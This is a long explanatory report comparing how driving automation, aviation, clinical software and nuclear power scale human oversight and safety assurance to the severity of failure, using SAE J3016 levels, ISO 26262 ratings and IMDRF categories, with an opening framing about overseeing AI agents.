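# Matching Oversight to the Severity of Failure: Driving Automation, Aviation, Clinical Software, Nuclear Power and AI Agents

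## Severity, autonomy and oversight: the terms and the four regimes

Cars, aircraft, clinical software and nuclear power plants all contain functions that a machine performs in place of a person. Each field has developed a procedure that engineers and regulators use to decide how much checking a function needs, based on the harm a failure could do.

More dangerous functions do not always get more human attention while they run. A lane-keeping system steers a car between the painted lines, and the driver must watch it continuously and correct it when it drifts. A nuclear reactor shuts itself down without operator action when its instruments detect dangerous conditions. A car that leaves its lane can kill its occupants and the people it hits, while a reactor accident can make a whole district uninhabitable for decades. People scrutinise the reactor's shutdown system heavily, but they do most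 of it beforehand, when engineers analyse, duplicate and test the equipment and a regulator reviews their work.

AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions with software tools or equipment, make the same question harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that no test before release can list everything an agent might do, because its developers built it to work without step-by-step instructions. People therefore have to judge its actions while it runs. The paper also argues that people do this job badly, and get worse at it the longer they rely on automation. If both claims hold, a company deploying an agent can't test it thoroughly and then leave it alone, as with a reactor, or rely on a person to watch it, as with a car. The company can still decide on oversight one function at a time, as the older fields do.

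### The terms

A passenger lift is a convenient place to fix the vocabulary. *Severity* is how much harm a failure would do if it happened. A lift car that falls ten floors would kill most of the people inside, and that stays true however rarely lifts fall. *Likelihood* is how often the failure happens, per trip, per hour or per year. *Risk* combines the two, most simply by multiplication:

risk = likelihood × severity

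Suppose, with invented figures, that a faulty door injures one passenger in every 100,000 trips, and that a fall injures ten passengers once in every million trips. The risks are equal, at 0.00001 injuries per trip, though the fall is ten times as severe. A rule based on risk alone would treat the door and the brake alike. Safety engineers mostly start from severity instead, because the likelihood of a failure depends partly on how well people check the equipment, so they cannot treat it as settled when deciding how much checking to do.

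An *autonomy level* is a label for how a machine and a person divide a task. Lift attendants once worked a lever and lined the car up with each floor by eye. A modern lift sets the order of its stops, levels itself and opens the doors. Lifts are now much more autonomous, but a fall would be just as severe.

Oversight takes three forms, depending on when it happens. *Prior assurance* happens before use, as when an inspector loads a lift and trips its emergency brake before the building opens. *Live supervision* happens during use, when a person can approve, correct or stop the machine, as a lift attendant could. *Follow-up oversight* happens after release and, for a lift, includes periodic inspections, accident reports and the power to close it down. Building owners stopped using attendants during the twentieth century, and passengers now rely mostly on the test before opening and the inspections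 afterwards.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight differently, into three types. In real-time oversight, somebody corrects single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers watch aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces rules and contracts. Real-time oversight is the same as live supervision, and the other two fall mostly under follow-up. All three concern a system already in use, so they exclude prior assurance. That is reasonable for a framework about human overseers, but it would leave out most of what keeps an airliner or a reactor safe.

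Live supervision needs the most care of the three, because the usual phrase for it, "human in the loop", covers several jobs. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where the person gives feedback for training. Only the first two are supervision in the sense used here. Even supervision makes different demands, and someone can be good at meeting one and very bad at meeting another. Gaube and colleagues distinguish handover, where a person takes control when the machine fails or reaches its limits, from error detection, where a person has to notice a bad output and override it. A third and harder standard is synergy, where person and machine together do better than either alone.

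Assigning a person to supervise a system does not guarantee that the supervision works. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs that combined very high responsibility with very little to do. Gaube and colleagues warn of a worse arrangement, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

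### The four regimes

On the road, the operator is usually a member of the public. A driving licence shows that its holder could once drive a car unaided, but it is little evidence that they can supervise software. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration sets vehicle safety standards, carmakers certify their own models against them, and the agency investigates defects and can order recalls. European authorities approve each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. A bad crash kills the occupants of a few vehicles, or dozens of people if a full coach burns, but one faulty software version can be installed in hundreds of thousands of cars. Oversight of driver assistance relies mainly on live supervision by the driver, with recalls as a backstop. A driverless taxi has no driver to supervise it, so oversight relies mainly on the company's testing. The levels of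 SAE J3016, the industry's scale of driving automation, mark where that shift occurs.

The deadliest aviation accident so far, a runway collision between two Boeing 747s at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Aviation relies most on prior assurance. The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency approve the design of each aircraft type after a long examination, and regulators license the airlines that fly it. Pilots hold a rating for that type and return to the simulator for regular checks, while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. Pilots and controllers also remain a working backup. When air traffic equipment fails, according to the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the safety of everyone in the air depends entirely on their skill.

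Clinical software ranges from dose calculators to programs that read scans, and its operators are clinicians or, with some devices, patients. The Food and Drug Administration regulates it in the United States. In the European Union, private bodies designated by governments certify all but the lowest-risk products. Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. Its failures can lead to a missed bleed, a late diagnosis or a needless treatment. Each failure harms one patient, but it can recur with every similar patient until somebody notices the pattern. For software that only advises, the main safeguard is the clinician's judgement. American law exempts some advisory software from device regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation. In the head-scan example, a senior radiologist also audits past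 decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

Nuclear power has the worst accidents and requires the most extensive safety assurance before operation. National regulators license the plants, and utilities run them with specially trained and accredited control-room staff. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes the safety case, a body of analysis that classifies a plant's components by their relevance to safety, checks the design against the regulator's requirements and supports the licensing argument. The paper also notes that an accident that kills nobody can still displace large numbers of people, disrupt an economy, raise energy prices and end construction projects in other countries, which is why the industry says that "an accident anywhere is an accident everywhere".

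Prior assurance has its own weakness, which is that a design mistake can go uncorrected for decades. Fukushima Daiichi is the standard example. When the earthquake struck in 2011, the running reactors shut themselves down as designed, but the tsunami then flooded emergency generators that the plant needed for cooling. Designers had settled the height of the seawall and the position of the generators before construction began, as Verma and Williams point out, so the mistake had been in the plant for about forty years. The reactors had shut down without the operators' help, but the plant could not do without them after the flood. Verma and Williams add that plant workers have long counted as an essential safety system.

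### From one scale of autonomy to several

Engineers once divided labour by sorting tasks between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people do better (improvising, reasoning inductively, exercising judgement) and what machines do better (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly). *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, which reprints the list, describes a popular notion of the time that a system was either automated or not. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of automation levels to counter that notion.

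*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed how an operator could control a distant undersea vehicle, its sensors and its mechanical arms with varying amounts of help from a computer. Murky water and delayed signals made direct control clumsy, and nobody could yet build a robot that could work alone. One computer program of the period unscrewed a nut from a bolt and dropped it in a box while the operator stood ready to press a stop button or pull on the control stick. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes that arrangement well. The ten levels below paraphrase the version the National Research Council printed in 1998.

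| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Taking it up or doing something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion after approval | Approving |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | Vetoing in time |
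| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Reading the report |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own program calls for it | Reading any report that comes |
| 10 | Selects and acts alone | Nothing |

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks, because an inattentive person who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6. From level 7 upward, the levels differ only in what the person learns afterwards, which is little help if the action cannot be undone.

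Critics complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that the 1978 report was never meant to give any. Twenty years later, the National Research Council panel on air traffic control recommended high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty and risk, and no higher than level 4, where the system offers a single suggestion, for riskier decisions. Handing an aircraft over to the next controller is low-risk because the consequences are easy to predict, but sending an aircraft an automatic instruction is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The panel allowed that designers might go beyond level 4 for riskier decisions if they guarded against lost vigilance and decaying skills.

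The panel tied its ceiling to uncertainty as well as severity, and the two cases differ in uncertainty. A rule based on severity alone would forbid the automatic reactor shutdown, but the effect of shutting down a reactor is well understood, and a needless shutdown mostly means lost electricity. A machine can have a great deal of autonomy over a severe hazard if one of its available actions is nearly always safe. Air traffic control has no such action, because aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Driving falls in between, since stopping is safe on a quiet street but much less so in the fast lane of a motorway.

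The panel also concluded that the ten levels applied only to choosing what to do, and it added two scales for other parts of a task. The scale for acquiring information rises as a system filters data, distributes it to the right people, combines it into something more useful, estimates its own confidence, cross-checks its sensors and answers requests in ordinary language. The scale for carrying out the action has only two values, manual and automatic. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published what became the standard version, *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. It divides a task into four types of function (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action) and gives each its own level of automation.

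A single number could not be enough, because very different systems would share it. For example, two tools might each suggest one way to keep a pair of aircraft apart. The first shows the controller all the traffic, and the controller speaks the instruction over the radio. The second hides every aircraft that it classes as irrelevant and sends the instruction by data link when the controller presses a key. Both are at level 4 for the decision. But if the second tool wrongly hides a third aircraft, the controller will see nothing wrong and approve a dangerous instruction. A person who approves an instruction can check only the information that the earlier, automated stages let through. Averaging the scales would not solve the problem, since a 7 on one and a 3 on another do not average to a 5 when the levels are, as the panel called them, qualitative and relative.

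### The procedure in outline

The four regimes use different vocabularies, but their procedures pass through much the same six steps. A lane-keeping system will do as the example.

1. Describe what the machine does, what the person does, and under what conditions. The system steers on marked roads, and the driver watches and corrects.
2. Rate how bad a failure could be. At motorway speed, a sudden swerve could kill people in several vehicles.
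3. Set the evidence that the developer must produce before release, and make it stricter as the severity rises.
4. Decide whether a person counts as a safeguard. The driver counts only if an ordinary driver would notice the swerve and correct it in the time available.
5. Release the function in stages, on a few roads or in a few cars at first, and widen its use as the evidence comes in.
6. Monitor it in service, restrict or withdraw it when it does harm, and return to the first step when a report describes a failure that nobody had foreseen.

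## Describing what the machine does and what the person does

The first step of the procedure is to describe what the machine does, what the person does and under what conditions. Carmakers have the most detailed vocabulary for this. It comes from J3016, a document that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued in 2014. J3016 is best known for its six numbered levels of driving automation, but the few definitions behind those levels are more useful for deciding on oversight.

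### The parts of driving

The April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the *dynamic driving task* as everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts:

- steering
- controlling speed
- monitoring the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing a response
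- carrying out that response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals

Choosing the destination and the time of departure are not on the list. A taxi passenger does both without driving.

Monitoring and responding together make up *object and event detection and response*, or event detection and response for short. A car that follows the lane markings at a steady distance from the van in front is steering and controlling its speed. If a ladder slides off the van, a person or the machine has to notice it, recognise the danger, and brake or swerve. Much of the argument about the levels is about which of them does this.

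The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a motorway feature that needs slow traffic, fair weather and good lane markings. Conditions can change during a trip, but a short stretch of worn markings doesn't necessarily take the car outside the domain, because the system may be able to use a digital map or follow the car ahead. If the markings stay unreadable for longer, the system prompts a person to take over.

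*Fallback* is the response when something breaks or the vehicle leaves its domain. A person may carry on driving. Otherwise the person or the system brings the vehicle to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. The name is a little misleading because, although parking on the hard shoulder counts, so can stopping in a motorway lane, where the car behind may not stop in time. SAE treats fallback as separate from driving because a system may drive well in normal conditions and still be unable to respond safely when something breaks or it leaves its domain.

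### Levels 0 to 5

The levels follow from who performs each of these jobs.

| Level | Steering and speed | Event detection and response | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
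| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

A system has to work continuously to rise above Level 0. Automatic emergency braking can prevent a fatal crash, but it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged, so a car with nothing else is Level 0. Ordinary cruise control is also Level 0, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control is Level 1 because it does react to that car. The lane-keeping system in the six-step outline is also Level 1, because it steers all the time, but SAE uses "lane keeping assistance" for a Level 0 system that intervenes only momentarily.

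At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time. It may respond to some events on the road but not all, so the driver has to keep watching and be ready to act even if no warning comes.

At Level 3 the system takes over event detection and response, so it performs the whole driving task while it is on. SAE calls the person in the driver's seat a *fallback-ready user* rather than a driver. They can stop watching the road, but they must respond if the system prompts them to take over or if something obviously breaks, such as a tyre. SAE compares this with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. The system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the prompt. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, told SAE International's magazine in 2021 that a Level 3 vehicle has to manage every urgent danger itself before it hands over,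 since it makes no sense to hand an emergency to someone who wasn't driving. She added that German law already reflected this.

Whether a driver's hands are on the wheel does not reliably show whether a feature is Level 2 or Level 3. Wendling gave the example of Super Cruise, a General Motors feature that drivers could use hands-free. It was Level 2, because it did not guarantee a warning every time something went wrong, and a camera checked that the driver was paying attention. A driver who switched from Super Cruise to a Level 3 feature might feel no difference in the steering, but would have to be ready to take over when alerted instead of watching constantly.

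At Level 4, responsibility for fallback passes from the person to the system. A car that can pull over by itself onto a clear hard shoulder is still Level 3 if it would need a person's help on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without anyone's help whenever the situation calls for one, and the people on board are passengers. A Level 3 car may also stop in its lane if the person ignores a request to take over for too long. It remains Level 3 because SAE International classes such a stop as a function of the vehicle, outside the automated driving system.

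People still have a role in Level 4 operation, though the label does not describe it. A driverless vehicle may stop in front of an object that looks too large to drive over, and a remote assistant may look through its cameras, see an empty bag and tell it to proceed. The vehicle does not need rescuing, but it may hit something solid if the assistant is wrong about the bag. Wendling gave the case of a car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The car is Level 3 if a person in the operations centre steers it round with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions that the car carries out by itself. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, published guidance on how companies should train, qualify and assess remote assistants (AVSC, 2026).

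Level 5 removes the limits on the operational design domain, so the vehicle can drive itself wherever and whenever a human driver could.

### Roles without severity

SAE describes the levels in the 2021 text of J3016 as "descriptive and informative, rather than normative", and states that the document imposes no requirements on driving automation systems. Manufacturers assign the levels to their own features. A level applies to one feature while it is on, so a single car can have Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams.

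SAE also defines these roles by what is expected of the person and the machine, not by what they actually do. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver, in SAE's terms, and the feature is still Level 1. SAE warns that nobody can work out a feature's level from observation alone. A test engineer who measures how often a car brakes for pedestrians can't tell from that whether its designers meant a person to be watching.

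SAE sorts driving automation features by five questions: whether the system controls either steering or speed, whether it controls both at once, whether it also performs event detection and response, whether it also performs fallback, and whether it works only within an operational design domain. None of these concerns how much harm a failure would do. The term "minimal risk condition" includes the word "risk", but it describes where a vehicle ends up after trouble, and it applies equally to a delivery pod and a loaded coach.

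A feature at a lower level of automation can therefore cause more severe harm than one at a higher level. A Level 2 feature might operate in a car on a motorway at 120 km/h, while a Level 4 shuttle might cross a campus at walking pace, about 5 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the car has 24², or 576, times as much as a vehicle of the same mass at the shuttle's speed. The shuttle could still crush someone, but the car could kill several people in different vehicles. A regulator might have good reason to examine the shuttle closely because it has no driver to correct its mistakes, but the lack of a driver does not indicate how severe those mistakes would be.

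SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), a later edition published in September, still covers Levels 0 to 5 and defines them by roles. The short descriptions of the levels are now plainer. Level 2, for example, is driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". SAE cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions, and says the document "is not a safety standard".

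### Scales for aviation, nuclear plants and medicine

Regulators and researchers in other fields have written their own scales for artificial intelligence. Before writing formal rules, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 to show companies what it might ask for. Level 1 is "assistance to human", such as a tool that suggests a radio frequency to the pilot. Level 2 is "human-AI teaming", in which a person and a machine share authority over an operation. EASA lists managing that shared authority among its main challenges. Issue 02 left Level 3, "advanced automation", for later.

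In 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal extends to Level 3, where the human user may be elsewhere or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). It also adds more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and logic. The names of EASA's levels do not refer to harm. Issue 02 covers the criticality of an application under a separate heading and adjusts its assurance requirements to the risk in a later chapter.

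The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, which covers fiscal years 2023 to 2027, sets out five levels that the commission calls notional. Level 0 is no AI. At Level 1, "insight", AI helps people with tasks such as optimisation or business processes, but only where it "would not affect plant safety/security and control". From Level 2 upward, the AI could affect them. At Level 2 it makes recommendations, which a person vets and carries out. At Level 3 it makes decisions and runs operations under human oversight, and at Level 4 it runs them without human oversight.

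The commission thus defines Level 1 partly by the consequence of failure. This is useful because an engineer must ask whether a tool's failure could affect the plant before labeling it Level 1. But the test is only yes-or-no, so above Level 1, an algorithm whose worst error would cause a minor disturbance can share a level with one whose worst error would damage the reactor core. The test can also conflict with the roles that the levels assign to people and machines. Software that pays a plant's invoices without supervision is harmless enough for Level 1, but at Level 1 the machine should only assist a human decision.

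The automatic reactor shutdown fits the scale even less well. The commission distinguishes *automation*, which follows rules people wrote in advance, from *autonomy*, in which a system has learned from data both when to act and what to do. Its example of automation is a reactor protection system. A conventional shutdown system therefore belongs at Level 0, although it acts without the operators and its failure could be catastrophic. The plan also suggests that higher levels may need more regulatory scrutiny. That may be sensible for AI tools, but applying it to the whole plant would make the shutdown system the lowest priority for scrutiny.

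*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for medical AI agents, adapted from scales for driving and surgical robotics and from recent scales for AI agents in general. At Level 1, the agent answers queries or fills in a draft report, and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it breaks a task into parts and uses specialised tools, and the clinician reviews its output before acting and can override it. At Level 3, it runs the whole process, from checking the quality of a scan to diagnosis, report and follow-up appointment, and calls a person only for exceptions. The survey found no current system that fully reaches Level 3. An agent's level depends only on how much control the clinician keeps, so a drafting tool is Level 1 whether it describes a sprained ankle or a bleed in the brain.

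| Scale | What changes as the level rises | Does it mention consequences? |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3016, Levels 0 to 5 | The system takes over driving, then fallback, then all conditions | No |
| EASA, Levels 1 to 3 | AI goes from assisting a person to working alongside one, then to operating with the person remote or absent | Not in the level names; EASA treats criticality separately |
| NRC, Levels 0 to 4 | Decisions pass from people to the machine | Yes: Level 1 covers only uses that would not affect plant safety, security or control |
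| Zhu and colleagues, Levels 1 to 3 | The clinician gives up direct control | No |

The same level number also means different things in different fields. A Level 3 car needs somebody ready to take over, while a Level 3 aviation system may have nobody present. Level 3 means human oversight in a nuclear plant, but very little human oversight on Zhu and colleagues' scale. A hospital or plant that borrows a rule about "Level 3 systems" from another industry should check what Level 3 means in that rule.

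### Do the levels form a ladder?

Critics often complain that people read J3016's levels as a ranking, with each level more advanced or safer than the one below. SAE and the trade press have sometimes encouraged this reading. OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving levels of driving automation are defined* said the original document described "a step-wise progression through the levels". When SAE redrew its public chart, SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) explained that the committee wanted to show how the levels relate to consumers' "increased safety and convenience". In medicine, Zhu and colleagues similarly describe an agent's readiness as rising from assisted to cooperative to autonomous.

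Reading the levels of driving automation as stages of progress or as a safety ranking can lead to bad decisions. A company that sees them as stages of progress may treat Level 3 as the natural step between Levels 2 and 4, even though the person in the driver's seat has a quite different role at Level 3. A buyer who sees them as a safety ranking may assume that a Level 3 car crashes less than a Level 2 car, which may be true but doesn't follow from the definitions.

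Wendling defended J3016 as a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent. Without it, she said, people would lack the words to argue about it. She called it an engineering standard "not really aimed at the general public", and compared it to a constitution on which more specialised documents build. She also rejected "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers use for systems they place between Levels 2 and 3. A maker cannot claim that a car does all the driving and also tell the driver to keep watching in case it makes a mistake.

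She is persuasive about Level 2-Plus, because no one can follow an instruction that lets them look away most of the time but not at the wrong moment. Her point about the audience is weaker, because SAE's own principles for J3016 include usefulness to law, the media and public discourse. Wendling also conceded that the designers of the public chart had found no correct way to draw event detection and response, which separates Level 2 from Level 3.

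The vocabulary has at least changed along with the arguments. It began with common terms for the technology and later added terms for human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance, as Eley, King and colleagues (2024) describe in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*.

Lawmakers have attached requirements to the levels that SAE did not. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reported in August 2026 that, from July 2027, Level 3 and Level 4 systems must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person. J3016 contains no such requirement, so China's ministry wrote its own and used the levels to decide which cars it covers. This standard does not cover Level 2 systems, although ministry figures put their penetration among passenger vehicles at 70.5 per cent.

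### Classifying a motorway pilot

Suppose a carmaker is preparing a feature called Motorway Pilot. The feature drives on motorways in dry weather at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes by itself. The designers intend the person in the driver's seat to be able to watch a film. If a sensor fails or rain begins, the car prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for ten seconds. It can park on the hard shoulder where there is one.

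Motorway Pilot is Level 3 under SAE's five questions. It steers and controls speed at the same time, so it is at least Level 2. It also detects hazards and responds to them while the person watches the film, so it is at least Level 3. It can't always perform the fallback, because on a stretch with no hard shoulder it depends on the person, and that rules out Level 4. It works only on dry motorways, which rules out Level 5. If the carmaker instead designed it for a driver who watches the road throughout, and told drivers so, much the same equipment would be Level 2.

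An engineer who knows only that the feature is Level 3 doesn't know how bad a failure would be. If a car travelling at 130 km/h fails to detect a stationary lorry, everyone in the car could die. A feature that works only in crawling traffic can also be Level 3, and its collisions would mostly damage bumpers. Carmakers rate how severe a failure would be separately, under the ISO 26262 standard.

The level also does not show how often the system misses a lorry. A poor system and an excellent one are both Level 3 if their makers designed them for the Level 3 role.

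J3016 refers only to "several" seconds for the person to take over. In the ten seconds allowed here, a car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres. Someone absorbed in a film has to look up, understand the traffic and take control within that distance. SAE assumes they can, because it defines the fallback-ready user as a person who is able and receptive. A person who falls asleep no longer fits this definition, but the feature is still Level 3. The carmaker has to decide whether a camera should check that the person is awake, and whether stopping in a live lane is acceptable if they do not respond.

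The description in the first step of the procedure should therefore include more than "Level 3". It should also record the speeds, roads and weather the system is designed for, the ten seconds the driver has to take over, and what the car will do on a bridge with no hard shoulder.

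## Rating how bad a failure could be

After a carmaker has described Motorway Pilot, including its speeds, roads and ten-second handover, the second step is to rate how bad a failure would be. Each of the four fields has its own scale, which covers both the harm and what could reduce it. In three of the fields, the harm is usually reduced by a person stepping in, but that person may not respond as expected. For example, engineers on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on pilots to respond in a way that they did not.

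### Aircraft

An aircraft maker begins with a *functional hazard assessment*. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes this as a systematic examination of what the aircraft and its systems do. For each function, engineers work out what would happen if it stopped, or if it kept running but worked incorrectly. They start early in the project and revise the assessment as the design develops. Each outcome is a *failure condition*, which they place in one of five classes.

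| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None |
| Minor | Slight loss of function or safety margin | Discomfort | Slightly more work |
| Major | Significant loss | Distress, possibly injuries | Significantly more work, or discomfort |
| Hazardous | Large loss | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too distressed or overloaded to work reliably |
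| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacity |

CS-25, the European certification standard for large aeroplanes, uses the same class names. A failure's class determines how rare it must be and how thoroughly the maker must analyse it.

The FAA classes a failure as catastrophic if it would cause multiple deaths, and it counts two as multiple. A failure that would kill two passengers therefore gets the same rating as one that would kill three hundred. This is reasonable in aviation, where most very serious failures destroy the whole aircraft, but the rating does not distinguish the loss of a business jet from the loss of a jumbo jet.

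Suppose, for example, that the captain's altitude display goes blank while the co-pilot's keeps working. The captain will notice at once and can read the other display, so the failure is probably minor. Now suppose that both displays show the aircraft 1,000 feet too high during an approach through cloud, with no warning. The crew could fly a working aircraft into the ground, so the failure is catastrophic. These two failure conditions involve the same function but are near opposite ends of the scale, mainly because it is much harder for the crew to notice a wrong altitude than a blank display.

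In the first case, the failure is classed as mild partly because of the captain's response. The FAA lets engineers count the crew's ability to recognise a failure and act on it as an "alleviating factor", but not as a substitute for sound design. Engineers must check that the crew would have the means and time to respond, and consider what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all.

### Cars

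Carmakers use ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in vehicles. Its grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), run from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade determines which of the standard's requirements apply, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the part of the standard that covers this stage of development.

Engineers rate *hazardous events*. A hazardous event is a malfunction in a particular driving situation, such as a loss of power steering on a bend at 100 km/h. The same loss in a car park is a different event with its own rating. Each event gets three scores, in wording that Jama Software's *A Complete Guide to Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASIL)* (2023) sets out in full:

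| Score | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredibly unlikely | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Most drivers could prevent injury |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
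| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Exposure is easy to misread. It measures how often a car is in the driving situation, not how often the part fails.

The standard combines the scores in a table, but simple addition gives the same result. If any score is 0, the event needs no ASIL. Otherwise:

S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A

A total of 6 or less gives "QM", for quality management, which means that the maker's ordinary quality controls are enough.

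Continuous lane keeping, or lane centring, shows how much the rating depends on the third score. An analysis for NHTSA, the American road safety agency, lists five hazards for such a system, including steering too much, which drives the car out of its lane, and steering too little, which lets it drift out. Suppose either happens on a motorway at 120 km/h. The scores here are illustrative.

- *A sudden swerve.* The car could hit a barrier or another vehicle and kill someone, so severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so exposure is E4. Few drivers could catch the car in time, so controllability is C3. The total is 10, which is ASIL D.
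- *A slow drift.* The car could hit the same barrier at the same speed, so severity is still S3, and exposure is still E4. But most drivers who are watching the road would notice and steer back, so controllability is C2. The total is 9, which is ASIL C.

The possible injuries are identical, and the grade falls from D to C only because the engineers assume that the driver will cope. Under guidance in an annex to the standard, C2 means that 90 to 99 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, so a malfunction can receive the lower grade even if up to one driver in ten could not.

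A backup computer would not have lowered the score. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* explains that controllability refers to control by the driver, not by the vehicle's electronics. The NHTSA analysts left duplicate sensors and similar protections out of the hazard analysis and considered them only when deciding how to meet the safety requirements. This order is logical because the grade is meant to show how good those protections need to be. It also means that engineers can count on the driver's response when they assign the grade, but not on the equipment they are designing.

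The driver's attention depends on the automation level. The C2 score for the slow drift depended on someone watching the road. At Level 3 that person may be watching a film, so the same drift becomes C3 and ASIL D. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a wider government study that included this system, found that some hazards can have different ASILs depending on the malfunction, the automation level or both. It also treated driver inattention as a foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2. NHTSA's analysts assumed that Level 1 and Level 2 systems would switch themselves off if the driver disengaged. The manual for one such system describes an alert and a shutdown within five seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 167 metres in that time.

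ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions. If Motorway Pilot's camera works properly but the software fails to recognise a stationary lorry, nothing has malfunctioned, and the carmaker has to address the danger under a separate standard, ISO 21448. Many of the worst failures of a feature that relies on machine learning are likely to be of this kind.

### Clinical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, proposed a scale in *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) for software that does a medical job without being part of medical hardware. The scale combines the patient's condition with how the software's output will be used.

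| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. A situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline in health. It is serious if accuracy matters a great deal but there is normally more time, so the user has a chance to notice a wrong recommendation. Output "treats or diagnoses" if somebody will act on it immediately or soon. It "drives" management if it guides the next test or treatment, such as by helping a clinician make a diagnosis. It "informs" if nobody will act on it soon.

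The tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans falls into Category III. A bleed in the brain can kill within hours, so the situation is critical, and the tool helps a radiologist who makes the diagnosis. IMDRF puts a similar product in Category IV because doctors use its analysis to choose the treatment for an acute stroke. That product distinguishes a blocked vessel from a bleeding one, and a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient who is bleeding.

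IMDRF's skin cancer examples show the same drop in rating. Software that identifies a lesion as malignant or benign is Category IV, while software that gives photographs and growth measurements to a clinician, who then decides, is Category III. The cancer is equally dangerous in both cases, but the second rating is lower because a person can catch the error before it causes harm, as with the car that drifts slowly out of its lane.

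IMDRF also lists the user's ability to detect a wrong output as a factor in safety, but the category reflects this only loosely, through the definitions of the three situations. For example, a Category III product stays in that category whether a radiologist checks every scan or accepts the tool's suggestions without checking.

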